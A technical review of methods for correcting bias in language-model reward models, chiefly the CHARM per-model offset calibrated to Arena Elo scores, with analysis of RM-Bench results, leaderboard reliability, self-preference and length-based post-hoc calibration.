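Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, measured the error caused by such rounding in a related task, estimating language models' Elo scores from the verdicts of an AI judge. The judge graded both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria. When they reduced each comparison to a win, a tie or a loss, the estimated ratings were off by 27.5 to 63.4 points on average, depending on the judge. The models were mostly in the right order, but their ratings were too far apart. Using win probabilities based on the difference in grades lowered the average error to 17.9 points.

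CHARM could keep its probabilities in the same way, although the procedure Zhu and colleagues describe uses hard labels. The Bradley-Terry loss also works with fractional targets, so the reward model in the example could train on 0.75, 0.52, 0.28 and 0.05, which average the intended 0.40.

### What the reward model can learn from the new labels

The final step is to retrain the reward model for one pass over the relabelled pairs. After that, scoring an answer no longer requires the offset or knowing which language model wrote it. Because the reward model still receives only the prompt and the answer, it can lower its scores for SimPO only through properties of the text that distinguish SimPO's answers from GPT-4o-mini's.

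This makes the correction usable on answers of unknown origin, but it also means that the reward model may learn from superficial differences. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, analyse preference data in which all answers come from the same two language models and one model's answer always counts as better. Suppose an irrelevant feature, such as a closing summary, occurs in a share p₁ of one model's answers and p₂ of the other's. Someone who saw only that feature could then guess the preferred answer with an accuracy of

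1/2 + 1/2 · |p₁ − p₂|.

This accuracy doesn't fall as the data set grows, because every pair has the same bias.

In CHARM's data, either model can win. If O wins a share w of the pairs, and the feature doesn't influence which ones, the same reasoning gives an accuracy of 1/2 + (w − 1/2) · (p_O − p_R) for choosing the answer with the feature. Suppose that 80% of O's answers and 40% of R's end with a summary. If O wins 80% of the pairs before the correction, choosing the answer with a summary is right 62% of the time. If O wins 40% after the correction, it is right only 46% of the time, so choosing the answer without a summary becomes slightly better.

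The retrained reward model may therefore learn to penalize closing summaries, even if people don't object to them and the original bias had a different cause.

Using more language models should make such shortcuts less reliable. Zhu and colleagues tried four, fitting all the offsets together to match the win rates for every pair. Only the differences between offsets matter, so they were choosing three numbers to match six win rates. The resulting reward model averaged 71.6 on RM-Bench, compared with 71.5 when they used only SimPO and GPT-4o-mini.

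### Results against the control

Any retraining can change a reward model, so Zhu and colleagues also trained a control version of each one on the same pairs with their uncorrected labels. These labels come from the reward model's own scores, so the training mostly reinforces the existing ranking. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench in percent, first as an average over all domains and then for chat alone:

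| Reward model | Mismatch degree | Average: original | Control | CHARM | Chat: original | Control | CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 | 68.7 | 68.9 | 73.9 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 62.5 | 63.1 | 64.5 |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 60.8 | 61.4 | 63.2 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 58.5 | 60.2 |

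Zhu and colleagues report an average gain of 0.74 points over the original reward models. The average gain over the controls, which is the fairer comparison, is 0.64 points. Skywork gained the most, while the Mistral model's average was no better than its control's. BTRM did slightly worse than before, but its control did worse still, so the offset doesn't seem to have caused the loss.

Chat accuracy rose above the control for every reward model, by 2.5 points on average and by 5.0 for Skywork. That makes sense, since Arena votes and the bias mostly concern chat answers. Accuracy on mathematics, code and safety did not rise consistently. On the difficult chat questions of the original RewardBench, the change ranged from a gain of 2.6 points for the Mistral model to a loss of 0.9 for BTRM. The published figures have no error bars, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

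RM-Bench also provides a check on how the correction works. Its hard comparisons pair a correct answer in a plain style with a wrong answer in a more elaborate one, while its easy comparisons do the reverse. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains in chat to a weaker bias towards particular response patterns, such as stylistic features. If that were the main effect, accuracy should rise most on the hard comparisons.

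| Reward model | Hard: control | Hard: CHARM | Easy: control | Easy: CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 47.6 | 49.3 | 88.5 | 89.4 |
| FsfairX | 45.8 | 45.4 | 85.4 | 87.5 |
| Mistral | 40.0 | 36.3 | 86.7 | 89.5 |
| GRM | 49.8 | 48.3 | 82.9 | 84.9 |
| BTRM | 35.3 | 34.8 | 91.3 | 92.1 |

All five improved on the easy comparisons, but only Skywork improved on the hard ones, and the other four got worse. The correction seems to have made those four rely more on elaborate style, at least as RM-Bench measures it. A reward model can evidently give SimPO lower scores without becoming less sensitive to style in general.

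*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that targets such features directly and has the opposite effect on the hard comparisons. The method edits only the weights of the reward model's last layer, to make the score depend less on attributes such as length and confidence. It chooses which attributes to correct for each new data set, using the answers and their scores but no preference labels. It needs neither Elo scores nor the names of the language models. In the paper's tests, the hard-comparison accuracy of the same Mistral reward model rose from 44.6% to 55.4%, and the average for five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. The Mistral model started at 37.5% in CHARM, so the two studies must have measured accuracy somewhat differently. The paper compares its method with two kinds of retraining, but not with CHARM.

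*One Bias After Another* removes length and uncertainty biases by deleting a single direction from the reward model's internal representation. It argues that no such global correction can work for model style, because style is entangled with content and its effect varies with the prompt. This objection doesn't rule out CHARM, which retrains the whole reward model, but it is a reason to expect side effects when the new labels differ from the old ones by a single offset.

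### Training on the votes directly

Arena has published many of its votes, so a reward model can be trained on them directly instead of on labels derived from the Elo scores that summarise them. Zhu and colleagues tried this by retraining the Skywork model on a public set of about 55,000 Arena comparisons. The model's RM-Bench average fell from 69.9 to 60.4, and its safety accuracy fell from 95.9 to 71.7. Its mismatch degree fell only to 0.459, compared with 0.03 after CHARM.

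They attribute this to the public votes including too few comparisons with the overrated model, whereas Elo scores combine its results against many opponents. That is an advantage for small research models. But the mismatch degree favours CHARM here, because CHARM fits its labels to the win rate that the mismatch degree measures. The large drop in safety accuracy also suggests that the two data sets differ in much more than their treatment of SimPO. A closer comparison would have kept CHARM's prompts and answers and collected human votes on a sample of them. That would also have shown whether people agree with the labels that the offset reversed.

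Errors in the Elo scores become errors in the target. With a later version of the leaderboard, the target for SimPO rose from 42% to 45%, and the corrected Skywork model averaged 71.4 instead of 71.5. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that Arena scores put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. This error matters less for an unrelated pair such as SimPO and GPT-4o-mini.

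### Does a larger mismatch predict a larger gain?

If it does, a developer could use the mismatch degree to decide whether a correction is worth making. Zhu and colleagues tested this by correcting the Skywork model for other language models, again with GPT-4o-mini as the reference. Gains are in points over the original reward model:

| Language model | Mismatch degree | Gain in RM-Bench average | Gain in chat |
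|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO | 0.639 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 0.225 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 0.155 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.088 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.048 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.032 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Across 11 pairs of language models, all scored by Skywork, the correlation between mismatch and gain was 0.747. This supports a positive relationship, but its strength is very uncertain. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.93, and it assumes the pairs are independent even though they share a reward model.

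Part of the correlation follows from the method itself. A small mismatch usually requires a small offset, which reverses few labels, so the corrected data are almost the same as the control data and the reward model should hardly change. More labels are reversed when the mismatch is large. The correlation therefore shows that reversing more labels helped Skywork, but not that the mismatch degree identified the right labels to reverse.

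Two other controls could separate these explanations. One would reverse the same number of labels among the pairs with the smallest margins, regardless of which model had won. The other would always label GPT-4o-mini's answer as better, since it is the stronger model. If either worked as well as CHARM, the precise Elo target would matter little. The only control in the main comparison uses labels with no reversals.

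The mismatch degree is also less useful for comparing different reward models. The Mistral model and GRM had nearly the same mismatch with SimPO, 0.528 and 0.508, but relative to their controls, the Mistral model gained nothing on average and GRM gained 0.6 points.

### Language models outside the correction

A correction for SimPO would have limited value if every overrated model needed a separate one. Zhu and colleagues therefore used the original and corrected Skywork models to score all 24 language models' answers to the AlpacaEval questions, and compared the resulting win rates with those implied by Elo. After the correction, the win rates against both GPT-4o-mini and SimPO were closer to the Elo-based values. The change against SimPO is less surprising, because lowering SimPO's scores raises every other model's win rate against it.

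The researchers then measured other models' win rates against Qwen2-72B-Instruct and mistral-large-2402, two language models that had not been used in the correction. These win rates also moved closer to the Elo-based values. The effect of retraining the reward model therefore extended beyond the two models in its training data.

However, both of the new models are large systems from companies. Reward models seem to overrate small, preference-optimised models most, and many of those have no Elo score to compare with. The most important test would be to have people compare answers from several such models with those of a reference model, then check whether a reward model corrected only for SimPO also rates them accurately.

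Zhu and colleagues ran all these tests, and no independent group appears to have published a replication. Repeating the experiment with current reward models would be especially informative because the five in the study date from 2024 or earlier. *One Bias After Another* found that newer reward models are still sensitive to model style, but it didn't test whether an offset would help.

### Training a policy model with the corrected scores

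A more accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to better selection or better policy models. Zhu and colleagues examined this in their DPO experiment, which used answers from two language models. They tested the trained policy model on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword.

IFEval is an odd choice for testing this correction, because it measures whether an answer follows explicit instructions, while the correction is meant to bring rewards closer to human preferences. A policy model could follow every instruction in IFEval and still write in the style that reward models overrate.

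DPO on answers from only two language models can also do little to improve a model. Curci and colleagues compared it with DPO on answers from many models, starting from OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small model that scored 61.6% on IFEval. The original data, with answers from many models and labels from an AI judge, raised its score by 7.8 points. Data from a single pair of models lowered it by 0.3 points on average across several pairs. Curci and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts like those described above, which let the policy model learn what distinguishes the two generators instead of what makes an answer good. In their two-model data, the larger model's answer always counted as better, so the shortcut is stronger than it would be with labels from a reward model. Still, training on data of this kind could easily hide a difference between two reward models.

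A better test would have people judge the trained policy models. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes such a test from 2024. The researchers used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by DPO, then entered the copies in the Arena and collected 12,190 votes. The copies differed only in the reward model used to train them, so differences in their ratings reflected differences between the reward models. Running the same test with the original Skywork model, its control and its corrected version would show whether CHARM leads to answers people prefer.

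DPO on a fixed set of answers also leaves out the main danger of reinforcement learning, which is that the policy model keeps changing and may produce new answers that the reward model overrates. A correction learned from SimPO's answers may not apply to these new answers. They could lack the features that the reward model has learned to penalise but have others that it still overrates.

One recent result suggests that calibration can survive such a change. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), researchers calibrated a reward for correct answers on the output of four language models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth, Qwen3-1.7B. They checked all 25,600 answers from each training run against the answer key. The reward's probabilities kept tracking the policy model's true accuracy, and the average reward never exceeded that accuracy. Correctness is easier to monitor than preference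 because researchers can reuse an answer key. To run the same check on CHARM, they would have to collect new human votes on the policy model's answers throughout training.

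## What a per-model offset can and cannot correct

CHARM first adds a constant to the scores of one language model's answers, then retrains the reward model on the labels derived from the new scores. Adding the constant can only repair comparisons between answers from different language models, but retraining can also change how the reward model compares two answers from the same language model.

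### Which margins move

Let m(y) be the language model that wrote answer y, and let Δ be the offset for that model. The corrected score is

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + Δ(m(y)),

and the corrected margin between answers a and b to the same prompt is

r′(x,a) − r′(x,b) = r(x,a) − r(x,b) + Δ(m(a)) − Δ(m(b)).

Per-model offsets shift the margin between two given models' answers by the same amount on every prompt. If one model wrote both answers, the offsets cancel and the margin stays the same.

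Suppose SimPO writes two answers that score 5 and 3, and GPT-4o-mini writes two that score 4 and 2. An offset of −1.92 lowers SimPO's scores to 3.08 and 1.08, so GPT-4o-mini's first answer now scores highest of the four. SimPO's first answer still scores 2 points higher than its second, so a developer who samples only from SimPO would pick the same answer as before.

| Use of the scores | Who wrote the competing answers | Effect of the offset |
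|---|---|---|
| Ranking language models by win rate | Different models | Changes win rates and possibly the ranking |
| Labelling pairs for DPO | Two models | Reverses the narrowest wins of the model whose scores fall |
| Labelling pairs for DPO | One model | None |
| Best-of-N | Several models | Can change which model's answer wins |
| Best-of-N | One model | None |
| Reinforcement learning | One policy model | None |

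In reinforcement learning, the optimal policy model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β). Adding an offset Δ to the reward multiplies this factor by exp(Δ/β), which is the same for every answer and so cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The offset depends on which model wrote the answer, not on its content, so a policy model that gradually learns to write like SimPO keeps its own label and never receives SimPO's offset.

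Fixed thresholds are an exception. If a developer keeps every answer that scores above 4 as training data, lowering SimPO's scores removes some of its answers from that data. But such a threshold depends on the overall level of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine.

A per-model offset therefore can't change the results of some common reward model tests. In the best-of-16 test by Malik and colleagues, one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote all the answers, so an offset would not change any choice. The same is true of the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", because one language model writes all four answers to a prompt so that they differ in whether they follow the instruction and not in general quality. An offset could change the result in the part that tests factual accuracy, where the answers come from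 a pool of nine models.

### What retraining changes

The retrained reward model sees only the prompt and the answer, so what it learns is a correction that depends on the text:

r_new(x,y) = r(x,y) + g(x,y).

To fit the new labels, g has to lower the score for features that are more common in SimPO's answers than in GPT-4o-mini's. Two answers from the same policy model usually differ in some of these features, so the margin between them changes. Suppose g subtracts 1 point for bold text. If a policy model's highest-scoring answer uses bold text and leads a plain one by 0.6 points, the plain answer now leads by 0.4. This can change the results of best-of-N and reinforcement learning with a single policy model.

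The training labels show which features could play this role. Zhu and colleagues counted stylistic features in the preferred and rejected answers of their training pairs, before and after applying the offset. Their counts imply these shares:

| Feature | Share found in preferred answers, original labels | Share with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 70% | 38% |
| Bold text | 55% | 47% |
| Exclamation marks | 54% | 55% |
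| Lists | 46% | 50% |

The offset turned some of SimPO's wins into losses, which also changed how often the features of its answers won, though nobody chose these changes individually. Lists ended up evenly divided between wins and losses, emoji and bold text went from mostly winning to mostly losing, and exclamation marks hardly changed. Emoji occurred only about 500 times, against almost 30,000 for bold text, so the reward model had far more examples of bold text to learn from.

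These are counts of labels, and a reward model may not learn every pattern in its labels. Zhu and colleagues also standardised the retrained model's scores on RM-Bench, averaged them for each of the benchmark's three styles, from plain to elaborate, and computed the variance of the three averages. Retraining lowered the variance from 0.123 to 0.099 for correct answers and from 0.058 to 0.049 for wrong ones, so it reduced the effect of style on the score by a fifth or less. The paper doesn't name the reward model it measured, but the figures fit Skywork's results best, since Skywork was the only one of the five to beat its control on RM-Bench's hard comparisons.

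### Errors that cancel

An offset is the right correction if the reward model overrates a language model by the same amount on every prompt. If the size of the error varies, the offset can remove only the average error.

Suppose people are evenly split between model O and model R on every prompt. On half the prompts, the reward model is right and gives O a margin of 0. On the other half, it gives O a margin of 4. The average win probability for O is then 74% when it should be 50%. The offset that brings the average to 50% is −2:

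| Prompts | What people choose | Prediction before | Prediction with offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | O 50% of the time | 98% | 88% |
| Second half | O 50% of the time | 50% | 12% |
| Average | 50% | 74% | 50% |

The mismatch degree falls from 0.48 to 0, yet every prediction is now wrong. The offset somewhat improves the predictions for the first half but adds error to those for the second half, which had been correct. The average error rises from 24 to 38 percentage points. The average log loss still falls, from 1.36 to 1.13, because log loss heavily penalises extreme overconfidence and the offset removes the worst cases.

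A reward model that gave 88% and 12% from the start would have a mismatch degree of zero, so CHARM would not correct it. A lower mismatch degree after a correction can't show that individual judgments have improved.

### Separate offsets for each category

If the error depends on the kind of prompt, a developer can fit one offset for each kind. Zhu and colleagues tried this with the Skywork reward model. They had GPT-5 sort the prompts into six categories, then fitted a separate offset between SimPO and GPT-4o-mini in each. The last column below is what the mismatch degrees imply if the target is 45%, as in the later version of the leaderboard, and every error favours SimPO:

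| Category | Mismatch degree before correction | SimPO's win rate by rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.894 | 94% |
| Other | 0.875 | 93% |
| Writing code | 0.736 | 85% |
| Creative writing | 0.538 | 74% |
| Following instructions | 0.411 | 67% |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 0.322 | 62% |

If all the margins within a category were equal, factual questions would need an offset of about −3.0 and mathematics questions about −0.7. Any single offset is therefore too small for factual questions or too large for mathematics.

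After retraining on the merged data, the reward model averaged 72.3 on RM-Bench, compared with 71.4 with a single offset and 69.9 for the original model. Most of the improvement over the single offset came in chat, which rose from 72.5 to 74.2, and mathematics, which rose from 62.9 to 64.2. The gain in mathematics makes sense if the single offset had pushed those labels too far. Code accuracy rose only from 54.4 to 54.5 despite a large mismatch, which is harder to explain. These results come from one reward model and have no error bars, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

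Zhu and colleagues say they used a single offset in their main experiments to avoid the extra work of labelling and processing categories. Sorting prompts with a language model takes fairly little work, but getting good targets would take more. The paper mentions no separate Elo scores for the categories, and people may well prefer SimPO's stories to its mathematics. If they prefer SimPO on 60% of creative prompts, a target of 45% for those prompts would remove a real strength. Measuring the win rate of one pair of models to within 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 votes, so six categories would take over 14,000.

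Smaller categories would reduce the remaining errors but require still more votes. Errors can also cancel within a category, for instance between poems and business letters. Two answers by the same model to the same prompt still get the same offset because they belong to the same category, so the margin between them doesn't change until the reward model is retrained.

### Elo scores as a target

Fitting an offset to the gap between rewards and Elo scores means treating the Elo-based win rate as correct and the whole gap as bias. The reward model may favour one of the language models, but the ratings may also be wrong, or the prompts may differ from those in the Arena. The voters may also care about different things from the people the reward model is meant to represent.

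Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used records of 2 million Arena comparisons and 243 models to examine how reliable the ratings are in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. In one experiment, they entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so a 17-point difference is unsurprising.

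If the ratings of SimPO and GPT-4o-mini were equally uncertain, the measured gap of 57 points between them would have a margin of error of about 29 points, and the target for SimPO could lie anywhere from 38% to 46%. That error is small next to Skywork's 79%, but it matters more for language models with a small mismatch. Between two equally rated models, an error of 29 Elo points alone would produce a mismatch degree of 0.08, which is larger than Zhu and colleagues found for two Llama models and close to their value for Qwen2.5-72B. Ratings based on more votes are more precise, but votes are unevenly distributed. Singh and colleagues found that models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while models from the small company Reka took part in at most 3.3%. The small research models that reward models seem to overrate most may therefore have some of the least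 certain ratings.

#### Private testing

Other errors don't shrink with more votes. Singh and colleagues found that Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If all the versions were equally good and each score had the margin of error above, the highest of 10 scores would exceed the true rating by about 16 points on average, and the highest of 27 by about 20.

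The paper's simulation shows larger gains, but the text gives inconsistent figures of about 100 points for 10 versions and about 50 points for 20. Those versions also differed in true quality, so part of the gain comes from choosing a version people really do prefer. Only the part due to luck is an error in the rating, and votes cast after the release would reduce it if Arena counts them.

The practice distorts an offset only if it inflates one model's rating more than the other's. Singh and colleagues observed no private tests by academic labs. If luck had added 20 points to the rating of a company's model, the target for an academic model such as SimPO would be about 3 percentage points too low, and the offset would penalise SimPO too much. Their data on private tests come from early 2025, after the release of GPT-4o-mini, so they don't show whether this happened in CHARM's case.

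Arena replied that it designed its policy to stop companies from reporting the highest score they received in testing, and that it publishes only the score of the model they release. The programmer Simon Willison, who quotes this reply, objects that it does not address the main point, which is that companies can still enter dozens of models, release the one with the best score and keep the other scores hidden.

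In a longer response, Arena disputed several figures, including a claim that open models made up only 8.8%. Its own statistics showed 40.9%. Most of this disagreement seems to come from different definitions of "open". Singh and colleagues report 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose weights are public but whose training data or code may not be. These add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

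The NeurIPS 2025 version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still reports the 27 private versions, but its abstract attributes them to "one provider" instead of naming Meta. Arena has kept revising its method, for example with the corrections for voters' biases in its 2026 log, so a target taken from the leaderboard depends on when it was taken. The gap between SimPO and GPT-4o-mini shrank from 57 to 38 points between Zhu and colleagues' two versions of the ratings, although neither model had changed.

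#### Different prompts and different voters

Even perfectly accurate ratings measure models only on the prompts that Arena's visitors enter. Those visitors are disproportionately software developers, and the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters. One set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions that mentioned *Star Trek* but none that mentioned Chaucer. According to Singh and colleagues, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

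Suppose people like two models equally in English, but choose one of them, O, only 30% of the time in other languages. With the language mix of January 2025, O's overall win rate would be 41%. A reward model tested only on English prompts could correctly predict a 50% win rate for O and still appear to overrate it by 9 points. The correction would subtract about 0.35 from O's scores and make accurate predictions wrong.

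Changes in the prompts cause a further problem when models leave the Arena, because a retired model keeps the results it earned on older prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, with the second kind becoming more common halfway through. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. When one of the four models retired at the halfway point, the final ranking differed from the one produced when all four continued. The simulation used deliberately strong reversals, so it shows that the error is possible but not how large it is in practice. The error could affect many models, since the researchers found that 205 of 243 had almost stopped appearing in comparisons.

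Companies can also train for the Arena's prompts. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a small model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed little, from 66.5% to 65.9%. An AI judge decided the wins, so part of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences. But if voters react similarly, a high Elo score may partly reflect how well a model suits the Arena. A reward model that gives such a model lower scores on other prompts isn't necessarily biased against it.

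Finally, developers have to decide which of the voters' preferences the target should include. Arena's "style control" adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry fit, so that the ratings estimate how models would compare if their answers had the same style. Suppose two models are equally good by this measure, but one writes longer answers and wins 57% of the actual votes. A reward model that also predicts a 57% win rate has a mismatch degree of zero against the ordinary ratings and 0.14 against the style-controlled ones. Neither target is wrong, because the ordinary ratings predict what people choose, while style control is meant to remove a preference that a developer may not want to reinforce.

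### Telling favouritism from quality

To show that a reward model is biased towards a language model, researchers have to rule out that the language model's answers are better. The same problem arises with AI judges. Malik and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that language models recognise and favour their own writing. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI judges favoured text from themselves or from closely related models. But when a strong model prefers its own answers, those answers may be better.

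Malik and colleagues dealt with this by having different reward models score the same answers. They took 977 prompts and collected one answer to each prompt from each of eight language models. Each reward model ranked the eight answers to every prompt, which avoids comparing scores on different scales. The researchers then grouped the reward models by base model, the language model each was trained from, and compared the groups.

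Suppose that reward models based on Llama place Llama's answers one rank above Qwen's on average, while those based on Qwen place Qwen's answers 0.2 ranks above Llama's. The quality of the answers can't explain the disagreement of 1.2 ranks, because both groups judged the same text. In symbols, if reward model i gives language model m an average score of

quality(m) + lean(i, m),

then subtracting the scores of two reward models for the same m removes the quality and leaves the difference between their leans.

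In the actual data, each group of reward models ranked answers from its own base model or model family higher than the other groups did. Malik and colleagues call the preference slight but statistically significant. The preference remained when they separated the reward models by training data, which also affected the rankings. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data, which include answers from a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork's data did.

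One weakness of this comparison is that a reward model might rank answers from related models higher because it judges them more accurately. Reward models based on Qwen are unusually good at mathematics, for example, so they might give a high score to a correct Qwen solution that other reward models score too low. The prompts in this experiment were general chat, which makes this explanation less likely.

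The other weakness is more serious for CHARM. If every reward model overrates the same language model by the same amount, the subtraction removes this shared bias along with the quality. All five of CHARM's reward models overrated SimPO, and so did AlpacaEval's judge. Comparing reward models with each other could not have revealed this, so Zhu and colleagues needed an outside standard such as Elo scores, which have their own errors.

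Questions with known answers offer another standard, because a right answer can be paired with a wrong one. Suppose a reward model prefers the wrong answer 10% of the time when it comes from an unrelated model, but 25% when it comes from the reward model's own family. Better quality can't justify the extra errors, at least if correctness is what matters. The family's mistakes might still be unusually plausible, but researchers can check this by giving the same pairs to reward models from other families. The test can also detect a bias towards a model like SimPO that reward models share, as long as they prefer its wrong answers to right ones more often than they do other models' equally plausible mistakes. But the test works only for questions with a right answer, and the bias that CHARM addresses is strongest in chat.

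### A bias spread over many styles

An offset for SimPO assumes that the problem belongs to one source of answers. The correlations between rewards and model styles in *One Bias After Another* suggest that favouritism is more diffuse. They depend on how closely an answer resembles a language model's writing, whoever wrote it, and the answers in the study came from 24 different models. Here are the correlations for six of the ten styles:

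| Style | AllenAI, based on Llama | Skywork, based on Llama | Skywork, based on Qwen3-8B | Skywork, based on Qwen3-0.6B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
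| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.07 |

All five reward models, including the two based on Llama, gave the highest rewards to text resembling Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't look like self-preference. The reward model based on Qwen3-8B had a correlation of 0.06 with the style of its own base model, slightly lower than that of the Llama-based reward model from the same company. These figures suggest that a reward model's base model explains little of the overall pattern, though they don't contradict Malik and colleagues, who found a slight lean in a different kind of test.

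The correlations don't control for quality, though. Text to which Qwen2.5-7B assigns high probability may be better than text to which the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B does, which would explain why all five correlations are positive for the larger model and negative for the smaller one. Disagreements between reward models are stronger evidence of bias. The style of Llama-2-7B has a correlation of −0.21 with the rewards of one reward model and 0.16 with those of another, and the two sets of rewards can't both be right about the same 4,800 answers.

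None of the five reward models particularly favoured the style of Gemma-2-9B, the model from which SimPO was made. In CHARM, Skywork's mismatch was also much smaller for the ordinary Gemma-2-9b-it than for SimPO. The two studies used different reward models, but together they suggest that SimPO's advantage comes from its additional training, not from Gemma's style.

A per-model offset adjusts scores by source model, so it cannot fully correct a reward model's preference for a style. The offset lowers all of SimPO's answers equally, although some closely resemble the favoured style and others hardly do. Answers from other models that share the style keep their advantage. If ten or more styles each have a small effect that varies between reward models, a developer would need many offsets, and each would remove only the average effect.

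#### Lineage effects in reinforcement learning

A reward model's lineage has its largest known effect in reinforcement learning. All 17 PPO runs by Malik and colleagues started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table leaves out three runs with deliberately poor reward models:

| Reward model | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on a Tulu model, trained on matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
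| Based on a Tulu model, trained only on Skywork's data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among 16 answers and the worst for PPO, where they barely improved the policy model. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model did not close the gap. There are only three such runs, but they differ consistently from the first group. This is surprising because Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both developed from the same original Llama model.

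*One Bias After Another* suggests that sensitivity to model style may be part of the explanation. A general preference for Llama's answers over Tulu's can't contribute, because PPO compares only the policy model's own answers, and a constant penalty on all of them would cancel. The reward models must have scored some of those answers too high relative to others. They did well on the starting model's answers in the best-of-16 results, so the errors probably appeared as training changed how the policy model wrote. Nobody has tested this directly. One could have the Llama-based and Tulu-based reward models score answers saved at intervals during training, and check where their rankings begin to diverge from people's.

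## Corrections based on length, format and other features

Corrections based on features of the text, such as length, can change which answer best-of-N picks and what a policy model learns in reinforcement learning, because two answers from the same model rarely have the same length. Adjusting rewards by a constant for each source model has no such effect, since the constant cancels out when one model wrote both answers. Feature-based corrections also work on answers of unknown origin and don't need Elo scores. But without Elo scores as an outside target, a developer needs another way to decide how much of the reward for a feature is a mistake.

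### Subtracting the average reward for each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a reward score as the sum of two parts:

observed reward = underlying reward + bias(length).

Two answers of the same length have the same length bias, so it cancels out of the difference between their rewards. When the lengths differ, the correction has to estimate the difference between the two biases, which Huang and colleagues do using the average rewards of other answers with similar lengths. This requires only a batch of answers that the reward model has already scored, without human labels or retraining.

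The simplest version averages the scores of all answers within a fixed distance of a given length. The main version uses local regression. For each answer, it fits a straight line to the scores of the answers closest in length, with the most weight on the nearest ones, and uses the line's value at that answer's length. Further rounds repeat the fit with less weight on outliers. The resulting values form a smooth curve of average reward against length, and the corrected score is the original score minus the curve's value at the answer's length. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

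Suppose the cold-water answer about the wine stain has 500 characters and the hot-water answer has 1,500:

| Answer | Length | Reward | Average reward at that length | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold water | 500 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Hot water | 1,500 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

The hot-water answer led by 0.6 before the correction and trailed by 0.6 after it. Its score was good, but only slightly better than usual for an answer of that length.

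The curve is reliable only if there are enough answers near each length and the bias changes gradually as answers get longer. The method also works for any other feature a program can count, such as headings, lists and bold text.

### When longer answers really are better

Huang and colleagues' third and most important assumption is that true quality is unrelated to length, meaning that the underlying margin averages zero among pairs with any two given lengths. Under that assumption, any slope in the curve is bias.

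In the example, the average reward rises by 1.2 points between 500 and 1,500 characters. Suppose 0.5 points of this rise come from useful detail and 0.7 from bias. If a 1,500-character answer scores 1.0 points higher than a 500-character one, removing only the bias would leave it 0.3 ahead. The correction subtracts the full 1.2, which puts the better answer 0.2 behind.

This error can't be detected from the scores alone, because they would be the same whether all or none of the 1.2 points were bias. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as human votes or pairs of answers that differ in length but not in content.

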